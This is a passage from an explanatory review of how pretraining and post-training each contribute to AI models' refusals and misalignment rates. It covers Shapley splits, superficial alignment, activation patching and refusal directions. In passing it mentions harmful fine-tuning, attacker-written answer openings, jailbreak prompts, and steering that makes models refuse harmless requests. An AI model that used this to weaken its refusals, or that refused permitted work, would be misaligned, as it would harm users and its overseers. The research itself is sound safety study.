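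The effect of tuning data may depend on the base model. Databricks made two assistants called Dolly 2.0 by fine-tuning Pythia models of different sizes on the same instructions. After tuning, the ratio rose from 1.83 to 2.69 in the smaller model and fell from 2.10 to 1.70 in the larger one, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the instructions had opposite effects.

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes an experiment that varies both model size and pretraining data. The researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, using models of four sizes to test whether the change affected gender bias more in large models than in small ones. Fine-tuning existing models could not separate the effects of size and pretraining data as cleanly.

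Findings about model size may also apply only within one model family. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that toxicity increased with size among Meta's LLaMA models, although the two largest were also trained on more text. The paper notes that Gopher and Chinchilla, which differ in size, were about equally toxic. Gopher was larger but less capable, so size and ability may have offset each other.

### Architecture

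Most assistants are transformers, so comparing them with each other can't show what that architecture contributes. Its contribution has become easier to study now that some developers release hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent layers.

One of these is Qwen3.8-27B, the model that harmful fine-tuning hardly affected. Domingues and colleagues point out that the training may have reached less of this network than of the others. They used LoRA, which changed the attention part of only 16 of the model's 64 layers and left the recurrent part of the other 48 as it was. The result may therefore not mean that hybrid models are more robust. The model is also one of the two newest in the experiment, and the other, Gemma-4-31B, had the next lowest score. Newer post-training methods might explain both results.

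Refusal doesn't seem to require attention layers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that transformers, hybrids and models with no attention layers represent refusal in similar ways, although they were trained on different data. That leaves open whether one architecture learns to refuse more reliably than another from the same training.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with recurrent layers and kept most of the training the same. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens.

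Merrill and colleagues then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid model. The table shows both models' scores before and after DPO, which used the same data for each.

| Test | Olmo 3, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, before | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Quality of chat replies (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |
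| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |

The models began with the same mathematics score, but the same preference data raised Olmo 3's score by 16.8 points and the hybrid's by only 3.4. The hybrid gained more on chat replies. The effect of this post-training therefore seems to depend on the base model's architecture. Software may explain some of the gap, because the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under the wrong settings. Small differences in the earlier training may also have contributed.

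These tests all measure ability. Merrill and colleagues did not examine safety, which they name as a question for future work. Matched comparisons of refusal, toxicity or misalignment across architectures are very scarce, so nobody can yet say how much of an assistant's good behaviour is due to the transformer.

To find out, researchers would combine two architectures with two pretraining corpora, one of them containing documents about well-behaved AI. With three random seeds for each combination, they would train 12 base models. They would then post-train each one with and without safety examples, producing 24 finished models. Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 for a run of similar size, so the 12 base models would cost about $420,000. Researchers would need to train all the parameters to avoid the problem with Qwen3.8-27B. They would also have to compare the architectures both after equal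 amounts of text and at equal levels of ability, since a hybrid that learns faster might refuse better only because it understands requests better.

A first step that takes far fewer resources would be to give Olmo Hybrid the safety tests that Latif and colleagues gave Olmo 3. If the hybrid's rate of unsafe answers stayed far higher than Olmo 3's after the same training stages, it would be hard to keep treating architecture as a background condition. A similar rate would be weaker evidence that architecture is a background condition, because it would come from one training run of each design and from requests that might be easy for both models to refuse.

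## Measure how much fine-tuning contributes

Someone who says that an AI model's good behaviour is "mostly pretraining" seems to have a percentage in mind. Researchers can calculate one in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same model because the methods measure different things: how many points of an improvement to credit to each stage, how much information fine-tuning added to the model, or how much fine-tuning changed the activity inside the network.

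### Shares of the variation between models

Some outcomes can't be divided among their causes. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. A refusal may be indivisible in the same way, because it needs both an ability to recognise harmful requests and a tendency to decline them.

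Geneticists avoid this problem by studying differences within a population. They don't ask how much of one plant's height is due to its genes. They ask how much of the variation in height goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. They measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest case,

total variance = genetic variance + environmental variance,

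and a trait's heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced this method, the analysis of variance, in 1918. Bourrat (2022) quotes a warning from the same paper against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'".

Lewontin's main objection is that the shares depend on which population we study. The same is true of AI models. Suppose that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining always raises a model's refusal rate by 30 points, and adding examples of refusals to post-training always raises it by 50. In a survey of models, a fraction p have the documents and a fraction q have the examples, and having one makes a model no more likely to have the other. The variance in refusal rates is then

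30² × p(1 − p) + 50² × q(1 − q).

If half the models have the documents and half have the examples, the examples account for 74% of the variance in refusal rates. If half have the documents but 98% have the examples, the examples account for only 18%, because so few models lack them. Yet the examples raise a model's refusal rate by 50 points in both cases.

A cause's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed that cause. Lewontin was replying to people who thought that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. He pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. Similarly, if every company gave its models the same post-training, post-training would explain none of the variation among them, even if all of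 them would be dangerous without it.

Interactions make the shares even harder to interpret. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) gives two invented examples in which plants of two varieties grow at three temperatures. The table shows the plants' heights. Variety A's heights are the same in both examples.

| Variety | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
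|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B, if the effects add up | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| B, if there is an interaction | 27 | 20 | 13 |

If the effects are additive, B is always 10 units taller than A, and genes account for 60% of the variance. Lu and Bourrat argue that this figure has a real but restricted causal meaning: the variance would fall by 60% if a grower switched to either variety alone. Lewontin also accepted that variance shares can be informative when effects are additive.

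In the example with an interaction, B is 22 units taller than A at the first temperature and 2 units shorter at the third. Genes account for 50.3% of the variance, close to the earlier figure. But growing only A would reduce the variance by 66%, and growing only B would reduce it by 34%. The 50.3% is the average of these two reductions, so it can't be used to predict either one.

Northcott's *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008) shows that the shares can lead to bad decisions even without an interaction. In his hypothetical field, fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation in height as breed does. A third of the plants get the best fertiliser, and the farmer can afford either to raise that to 40% or to switch every plant to the best breed. The fertiliser would add 3 units to the average height and the breed would add 5, so the breed is the better purchase. If the farmer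 could afford the best fertiliser for half the plants, it would add 7.5 units and be the better purchase.

Northcott therefore measures the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W),

where E is the outcome, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is a specified alternative and W is everything else, which stays the same. He thinks this works for a single plant too. People say that nobody can divide one plant's height between genes and environment because they imagine removing one of them entirely, and then no plant grows at all. If they imagine a different breed or a different fertiliser instead, each comparison gives a definite number. The same goes for replacing a model's pretraining corpus instead of removing it.

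*Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) suggests that Lewontin and one of his critics, Neven Sesardic, disagree partly because they mean different things by genetic causation. If we only want to explain the differences among today's models, a variance share may be the right number, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if we changed their training.

Even for that limited purpose, a survey of released assistants would be hard to interpret. A company that selects its pretraining text carefully may also take more care over post-training, and nobody could then tell from the survey alone which stage made its assistant behave well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a similar problem with plants whose genes make them tall and also lead them to grow in richer soil, which adds to the variation in height. Cross-tuning avoids this problem, but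 it doesn't identify which features of a base model matter. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, similarly notes that it is difficult to get from observing that plant varieties differ to identifying the measurable factors behind the difference.

### Dividing one improvement between two stages

A developer can divide an improvement between two additions after training models with both, with each one alone, and with neither. A common method is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. The developer imagines making the additions one at a time, notes how much each one changes the outcome, and averages each one's effect over the possible orders, of which there are only two here.

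Tice and colleagues measured all four combinations needed for this, because they tested models with and without documents about well-behaved AI, before and after post-training. Write M₀₀ for the misalignment rate with neither the documents nor post-training, M₁₀ for documents only, M₀₁ for post-training only and M₁₁ for both. The documents' share of the improvement is

½ [(M₀₀ − M₁₀) + (M₀₁ − M₁₁)],

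and the share of post-training is

½ [(M₀₀ − M₀₁) + (M₁₀ − M₁₁)].

The two shares always add up to the whole improvement, M₀₀ − M₁₁.

In the paper's headline figures, the rate is 45% with neither the documents nor post-training, 9% with the documents only, 34% with post-training only and 9% with both. The documents lower the rate by 36 points without post-training and by 25 points with it, an average of 30.5 points. Post-training lowers the rate by 11 points without the documents and doesn't change it with them, an average of 5.5 points. By these averages, pretraining would account for 85% of the improvement and post-training for 15%.

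However, these figures come from two different prompts, because only the post-trained models' prompt included the words "helpful, honest, and harmless". With matching prompts, the four rates are 44.7%, 9.2%, 41.0% and 12.4%. The documents then lower the rate by 35.5 points before post-training and 28.6 points after it, so their share is the average, 32.05 points. Post-training lowers the rate by 3.7 points without the documents and raises it by 3.2 points with them, so its share is 0.25 points. Changing a few words in the prompt therefore reduces post-training's share of the improvement from 15% to less than 1%.

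We can repeat the calculation for Tice and colleagues' other sets of models. The table gives the shares in percentage points, always with the matching prompt.

| Comparison | Documents | Post-training | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article scenarios | 32.05 | 0.25 | 32.3 |
| Textbook scenarios | 31.45 | −1.45 | 30.0 |
| Documents added only at the very end | 35.20 | −4.90 | 30.3 |
| Starting from the model that read about misaligned AI | 28.00 | 10.40 | 38.4 |

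A negative share means that post-training made the rate worse on average. The last row replaces the ordinary corpus with the one that included documents about badly behaved AI. Post-training followed the same procedure in every row, but its share is much larger in this one because it improved that model by 24 points. Differences of a point or two are too small to interpret, because the error margins on the rates are about that size.

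These shares are therefore specific to one pipeline and one test. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety data did not target the behaviour in the test scenarios. A developer who aimed the post-training at those scenarios might get very different shares.

Post-training can contribute more on another measure of the same models' behaviour. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test that covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The base models' scores differed according to what they had read, but post-training removed most of the effect. The contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning were also very different from those in the table in the earlier experiment that inserted safety verdicts into training text. When an attacker writes the opening of the answer, adding verdicts to pretraining accounts for 4.5 points of the reduction in harmful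 answers, and adding them to the fine-tuning data accounts for 52.3.

Shapley shares also don't show how additions interact. In one of the earlier invented cases, the model needed both additions to reach a refusal rate of 80%, while in the other, either addition was enough. Each addition gets a share of 40 points in both cases, because it contributes 80 points in one order and 0 in the other. Yet a developer could safely drop one of the additions only in the second case. It is therefore better to report all four refusal rates along with the shares.

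The method works for more than two factors, but it needs more models. Tice and colleagues also filtered discussion of AI out of some of their corpora, which gives three factors, eight combinations and six possible orders. On the article scenarios, filtering lowers the rate by 13.8 points if it comes first and by 1.8 points if it comes last. Averaged over all six orders, its share is 7.6 points, compared with 28.0 for the documents and −1.5 for post-training. This average divides the credit fairly, but it shouldn't be used to forecast what filtering would do for a developer who had already added the documents.

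### How much information fine-tuning adds

People who say "mostly pretraining" may mean that the model already knew nearly everything it needed and fine-tuning only taught it to use that knowledge, rather than that pretraining accounted for most of an improvement in points. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 examples was enough to make it follow instructions well. They called the resulting model LIMA and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches them which formats to use with people.

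The hypothesis was hard to test because it didn't define "knowledge" or "abilities". Supporters cited different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters must change, or how much a good prompt can achieve. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems unaided would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English and plan each solution. If the program can use a pretrained model, it may need to contain little more than a prompt. The complexity of task T at score δ,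 given a model with parameters θ, is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. A task's complexity is defined relative to a target score, so supporters and critics can both be right if a good score takes very little training and the last few points take a great deal.

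Nobody can calculate this length exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and measured their length, so the shortest program is at most as long as the ones they found. Some of the programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of additional parameters. They didn't count standard software libraries or the process that produced the program, so a program can be very short even if finding it took a long search and a lot of computation.

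They tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. On their own, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the largest Olmo to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Even the longest programs did not substantially improve on that score.

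Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on untrained and post-trained versions. An untrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo scored at most 1.1% on the mathematics problems with any program they added. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. On a test of following instructions, the pretrained model needed a program of about 3.1 megabytes to reach its best score, and after post-training the scores again levelled off at about 1.25 kilobytes.

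On these tests, pretraining made good scores possible and post-training made them much easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that part of the post-training effect may be an artefact, because the post-training data for these models included the training examples for both tests. Besides shortening the programs, post-training raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and nobody found a program that got the pretrained model that far.

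The amount of information also depends on how we store it. One earlier method compresses the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model to about one bit per parameter, which would be about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. But the largest dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is only about 30 million bits, and someone could reproduce the fine-tuning by storing that data and running the training again. The same fine-tuning therefore seems about a hundred times larger when we store the changes to the parameters instead of the data.

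None of these tasks measures refusals or honesty. A small amount of information can also make a very large difference to behaviour when the choice is only between two characters. In the earlier example of a careful and a heedless character, post-training favoured the careful one by a factor of nine and raised the refusal rate from 50% to 90%. A factor of nine is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits of information.

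### When changing the last layer is enough

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to good behaviour. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing only its final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The earlier layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay as pretraining left them.

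The researchers started with two sizes of Llama 2, a base model from Meta, and trained only the final layer to imitate the token probabilities of the finished chat model. The table compares the result with the base model, the chat model and two other simple methods. One prompts the model with a few sample exchanges, and the other fine-tunes it on LIMA's examples. Figures are percentages, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 13-billion-parameter model second.

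| Version | School mathematics, correct | Harmful requests, unsafe answers | Factual questions, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 / 6.6 | 66 / 80 | 34 / 23 |
| Prompt with samples | 4.9 / 17.7 | 7 / 5 | 41 / 50 |
| LIMA's examples | 5.8 / 11.4 | 84 / 82 | 42 / 51 |
| New final layer only | 14.0 / 22.6 | 0 / 0 | 66 / 55 |
| Finished chat model | 23.0 / 32.4 | 0 / 0 | 68 / 71 |

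With a new final layer, the models gave no unsafe answers to the harmful requests, just like the chat models. They also stopped producing toxic text on a separate test. In mathematics, they achieved only 53% and 62% of the chat models' improvement. The result for factual questions is less clear, because the smaller model nearly caught up with its chat version while the larger one remained 16 points behind.

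In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a new final layer helps the base model to work more methodically but doesn't make it any better at addition. The question asks for the total cost of some pastries. Without the new layer, the base model adds up three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With it, the model imitates the chat model's orderly style and correctly works out that the three items cost $204, $160 and $330, but then adds these up to $894. The chat model gives the correct total of $694.

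Post-training therefore seems to contribute less to refusing direct requests for harmful things than to solving problems. The base model's internal state must already have contained enough information about harm for a new final layer to use. But this doesn't show that post-training changed only the final layer of the chat model. The new layer also learned from the chat model's outputs, so the full post-training had to happen first.

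The LIMA row shows that small changes can have different effects. Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples made both models answer more of the harmful requests, although the same examples had taught other models to follow instructions well. A sample prompt, which changed no parameters, removed most of the unsafe answers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues criticise the definition because they see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a single layer can read it out. They also found that changing only the final layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. A task that fails Chen and colleagues' test may still need very little new information. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo couldn't do well at mathematics with a new final layer, but it could with a short program of another kind.

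### How much changes inside the network

Researchers can also measure how much fine-tuning affects a model's internal activity on a single prompt. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) splits what each layer adds into two parts. The pre-training component, P, is what the same layer of the base model would have added to the same list. The fine-tuning component, F, is what the fine-tuned layer actually adds, minus P.

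They then add up each component over all the layers and calculate

Tuning Contribution = ‖sum of F‖ / (‖sum of P‖ + ‖sum of F‖),

using the list for the last token of the prompt. The bars mean that we add up the absolute sizes of the numbers in the list. The result is always between 0 and 1. Suppose a toy network has two layers and only one number in its list. If the base layers would have added 6 and 2, and fine-tuning adds a further 1 in each layer, the Tuning Contribution is 2 / (8 + 2), or 0.2.

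As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared 97-token excerpts of web pages, which resemble pretraining data, with conversations written for training assistants. They expected fine-tuning to be more active on the conversations. They scored how well the Tuning Contribution separated the two by the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen conversation than for a randomly chosen excerpt, so a score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The score was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight of the nine models they tested, but only 0.63 for the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, a version of Google's Gemma. They also report that prompts designed to get round safety training tend to lower the Tuning Contribution.

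A Tuning Contribution of 0.2 does not mean that fine-tuning caused 20% of the answer. Both components depend on the list that the fine-tuned model has produced so far. If fine-tuning changes the list in an early layer, the base model's later layers may produce very different output, and the formula counts that output as part of P. Changes can also cancel out. If fine-tuning adds 3 in one layer of the toy network and subtracts 3 in the next, the Tuning Contribution is 0, even though fine-tuning changed the number that the second layer received.

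Other internal measures can give different results for the same fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues also compared only the final lists of the base and fine-tuned models. Their prompts to Llama 2 contained several examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the final lists shrank at first, while the Tuning Contribution rose. They suggest that the base model was learning to refuse from the examples, so the two models' outputs became more alike even as fine-tuning had more effect on the steps in between.

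Small internal changes can determine how a model answers because it has to choose one token at a time. Suppose a base model answering a harmful request gives "Sure" a score of 5.0 and "Sorry" a score of 4.8. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, fine-tuning that adds 0.4 to "Sorry" changes the first word. The rest of the answer then has to follow from "Sorry", so it will probably be a refusal. Adding 3 to the score for "Sure" would be a much larger change but would leave the first word the same. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and that a new final layer was enough to remove nearly all of the difference there.

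Small changes can also grow as they pass through the network. Nuti and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far apart the two models' final lists can be. It includes the factor

(1 + k)ᴸ,

where L is the number of layers and k is the most that the base model's layers can magnify a change in their input. If k is 0.1 and the network has 32 layers, this factor is about 21. The limit doesn't show that small changes usually grow this much, only that a small fine-tuning component is no guarantee of a small effect.

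Nuti and colleagues also made the fine-tuning component larger or smaller while the model was running. Increasing it by 25% made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model agree with Christian beliefs 24% more often. The same kind of adjustment often changed the answers much less for other opinions and other models.

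## Trace the behaviour to parts of the network

The size of a change inside a network is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. To learn which parts matter, researchers have to alter them and watch what the model does. These experiments can help show whether post-training built a new internal representation, such as a pattern of activity that marks a request as harmful, or repurposed one from pretraining.

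### Direct and indirect effects

Regular exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack, partly by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure is a mediator here, something through which a cause produces its effect. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through a chosen mediator and a part that does not.

Suppose the cause is post-training, the mediator is one internal representation, and the outcome is the percentage of questions that a model answers truthfully. Let Y(a, m) be that percentage, where a is 1 if the rest of the network has had post-training and 0 if it hasn't, and m is the version of the representation in use. M₁ is the post-trained model's version and M₀ is the base model's. Then

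total effect = Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀),

direct effect = Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀),

indirect effect = Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀).

The direct effect is what post-training would achieve if the representation stayed as it was in the base model. The indirect effect is what the new representation would achieve in an otherwise unchanged base model. The table gives invented figures for the four combinations.

| Rest of the network | Representation | Truthful answers |
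|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 30% |
| Base | Post-trained | 55% |
| Post-trained | Base | 50% |
| Post-trained | Post-trained | 90% |

The total effect is 60 points, the direct effect 20 and the indirect effect 25. The other 15 points come from an interaction, because the new representation increases truthful answers more when the rest of the network has also had post-training. If we put the base model's representation back into the finished model, truthful answers fall by 40 points rather than 25. The representation therefore accounts for 42% or 67% of the total effect, depending on which model we start from.

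These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can give a person who exercises the exact blood pressure they would have had without exercising. Researchers have to estimate the effects from data on many people, using assumptions they can't fully check. In a neural network, a researcher can make the equivalent change directly by copying numbers from one run into another.

### How activation patching works

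Copying internal activity from one run of a network into another is called activation patching. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to find where models store facts. They gave a model pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, after four labelled examples that prompt it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". For each pair, they ran the model three times:

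1. They ran it on the true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved the internal state for every token at every layer.
2. They ran it on the false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and saved those states too.
3. They ran it on the false statement again, but replaced one state (one token at one layer) with the matching state from the true statement.

After each replacement they calculated

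log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")],

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If the model originally gave "TRUE" a probability of 0.1 and "FALSE" 0.9, the result would be −2.2. If the replacement changed these to 0.8 and 0.2, it would be +1.4, and we could conclude that the replaced state carries information about which city is in France. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the places that matter.

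In this experiment, the change of city causes the runs to differ. Post-training can't explain the difference, because all three runs use the same model. A map of one finished model therefore can't show what post-training did.

Researchers can study the effect of post-training by mapping the base model in the same way and comparing the two maps. They can also patch between the models by saving a state from one and inserting it at the same token and layer of the other. This is possible because post-training normally doesn't change the network's architecture, so every state in the base model has a counterpart in the post-trained one. If the inserted state has its usual effect, the receiving model can use the other model's representation.

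### Facts stay where they were

Du and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished Instruct version and with a version given only supervised fine-tuning. They used seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, numbers and Spanish words. In every set, the base model's map correlated with each tuned model's map at about 0.98 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect match. The results for Mistral 7B were mostly similar. The one large exception was a fine-tuned Mistral on negated translation statements, but that model called most false statements true even without patching, so its map is not very informative.

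These correlations may make the maps look slightly more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every score in the lower half of the range to zero, and places where both models score zero can raise the correlation. Some scores still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the subject, the object and the last token were the important places in both models.

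Patching states from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that don't work in the base model.

### Truth and refusal give different answers

A representation can also be a direction. A network's state at one token is a list of numbers, which gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If we average the states for true statements and subtract the average for false ones, we get an arrow from "false" towards "true". Adding this arrow to the state should make the model more likely to call a statement true, and subtracting it should make the model less likely to do so.

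To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the base and tuned models were very similar. They then tested whether the base model's direction could change the Instruct model's answers. For false statements, they measured its effect by

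(D after − D before) / (1 − D before),

where D is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). They used the mirror image of this formula for true statements. A score of 1 means that the intervention changed the answers as much as it possibly could.

| Statements about | Base direction in base model | Instruct direction in Instruct model | Base direction in Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
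| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction, and slightly better in five of the six tests. This is good evidence that post-training preserved the way the model represents truth. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, because the task was to label statements, not to tell a user the truth, and a model could represent a claim as false and still assert it.

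Du and colleagues found each model's refusal direction in the same way, by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama 3.1, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmless requests that each tuned model refused when the researchers added a refusal direction to its state.

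| Tuned model | Nothing added | Its own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In three of the four models, the refusal direction taken from the base model worked far worse than the post-trained model's own. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. So in the same two versions of Llama 3.1, post-training barely changed the representation of truth but substantially changed the one that produces refusals. Neither the claim that the base model already had everything nor the claim that post-training built it is right for both representations.

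The fine-tuned Llama is an exception, since the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left this model unusually likely to refuse, and that DPO later reduced the tendency in the Instruct model. But the two models were post-trained separately, the fine-tuned one on Ai2's Tulu 3 data and the Instruct model by Meta with its own recipe. Any difference between the recipes could therefore explain why the Instruct model's rate was 8% rather than 85%.

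When the researchers added the fine-tuned model's direction to the Instruct model, the Instruct model refused 98% of harmless requests. The two models had evidently learned compatible directions in separate post-training. The base model they share may have made such directions easy to learn, or their training data may have been similar.

Some of the mismatch between the Llama directions could also come from the method, because Du and colleagues searched for the token at which each direction worked best and chose a different one for each version of Llama. That can't explain the poor results for Gemma and Qwen, where they used the last token of the prompt for both the base and the tuned model.

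### Base models already refuse some requests

Two pieces of work from 2024 seem to point the other way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the refusal directions of four tuned models and looked for them in the matching base models. The base models' states had high cosine similarity with the tuned model's direction on harmful requests and low similarity on harmless ones. The researchers inferred that safety training had repurposed an existing representation.

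They also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, and their tuned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random. The researchers note that the exact figures depend on how they worded the prompts.

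Kissane and colleagues then added refusal directions, taken from both the tuned and the base models, to the base models. The base models then refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, and the researchers could also make them refuse harmless ones. A base model must therefore already have some machinery that turns such a signal into a refusal. For Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Its base version gave short, blunt refusals and its tuned version gave long, moralising ones, and the base model's direction often made the model say it did not understand the request.

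Du and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so differences between models can't explain why their conclusions differ from those of Kissane and colleagues. But Kissane and colleagues put the tuned model's direction into the base model, where it worked, while Du and colleagues put the base model's direction into the tuned model, where it mostly didn't.

Both results can be true. Suppose a model's state is just two numbers, the first of which measures activity along the tuned model's refusal direction. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (4, 0) in the tuned model and by (1, 5) in the base model. The base model's activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones along the refusal direction, so someone looking for that direction would find it. Yet the two differences have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, and adding (1, 5) to the tuned model gives it a quarter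 of the push towards refusal that (4, 0) would. Du and colleagues added each direction once, at its original size, while Kissane and colleagues could adjust the strength. Adding more of the base direction might have had more effect in Du's experiment.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

The second number in that example could stand for anything else that distinguishes harmful requests in a base model, such as their subject matter. This suggests that the findings may be compatible if a model recognises harm in one step and acts on it in another. Pretraining may supply most of the first step, while post-training makes the second reliable. Arditi and colleagues allow for this possibility by acknowledging that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead.

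*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides the best evidence that there are two steps. The researchers examined tuned models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the formatting that marks the start of the reply. They focused on the models' mistakes. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted looked like other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they looked like harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

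That could still mean the models had changed their assessment of the request between the two points. To rule this out, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but when they pushed it along the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No". Either push can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request, but only the first seems to change its assessment of the harm.

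Two papers from 2026 support the separation. *HARC* compares the harmfulness and refusal directions at different depths and reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kind of structure in five model families. Zhong and Li's *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* builds on earlier work to describe three stages: the network detects harm in the request, gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and expresses the refusal in its late layers.

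All this evidence about separate steps comes from tuned models, so we need base models to show that the first step existed before post-training. Arditi and colleagues found that base models' states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones along the tuned model's direction. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 also supports an earlier origin. A new final layer was enough to stop the base model's unsafe answers, and that layer could only use information the base model had already computed.

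The second step is not entirely new either. Base models sometimes refuse, and they can continue a refusal once it has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that continuing to refuse after the words "I cannot" is a normal pattern in language that models should already have learned in pretraining.

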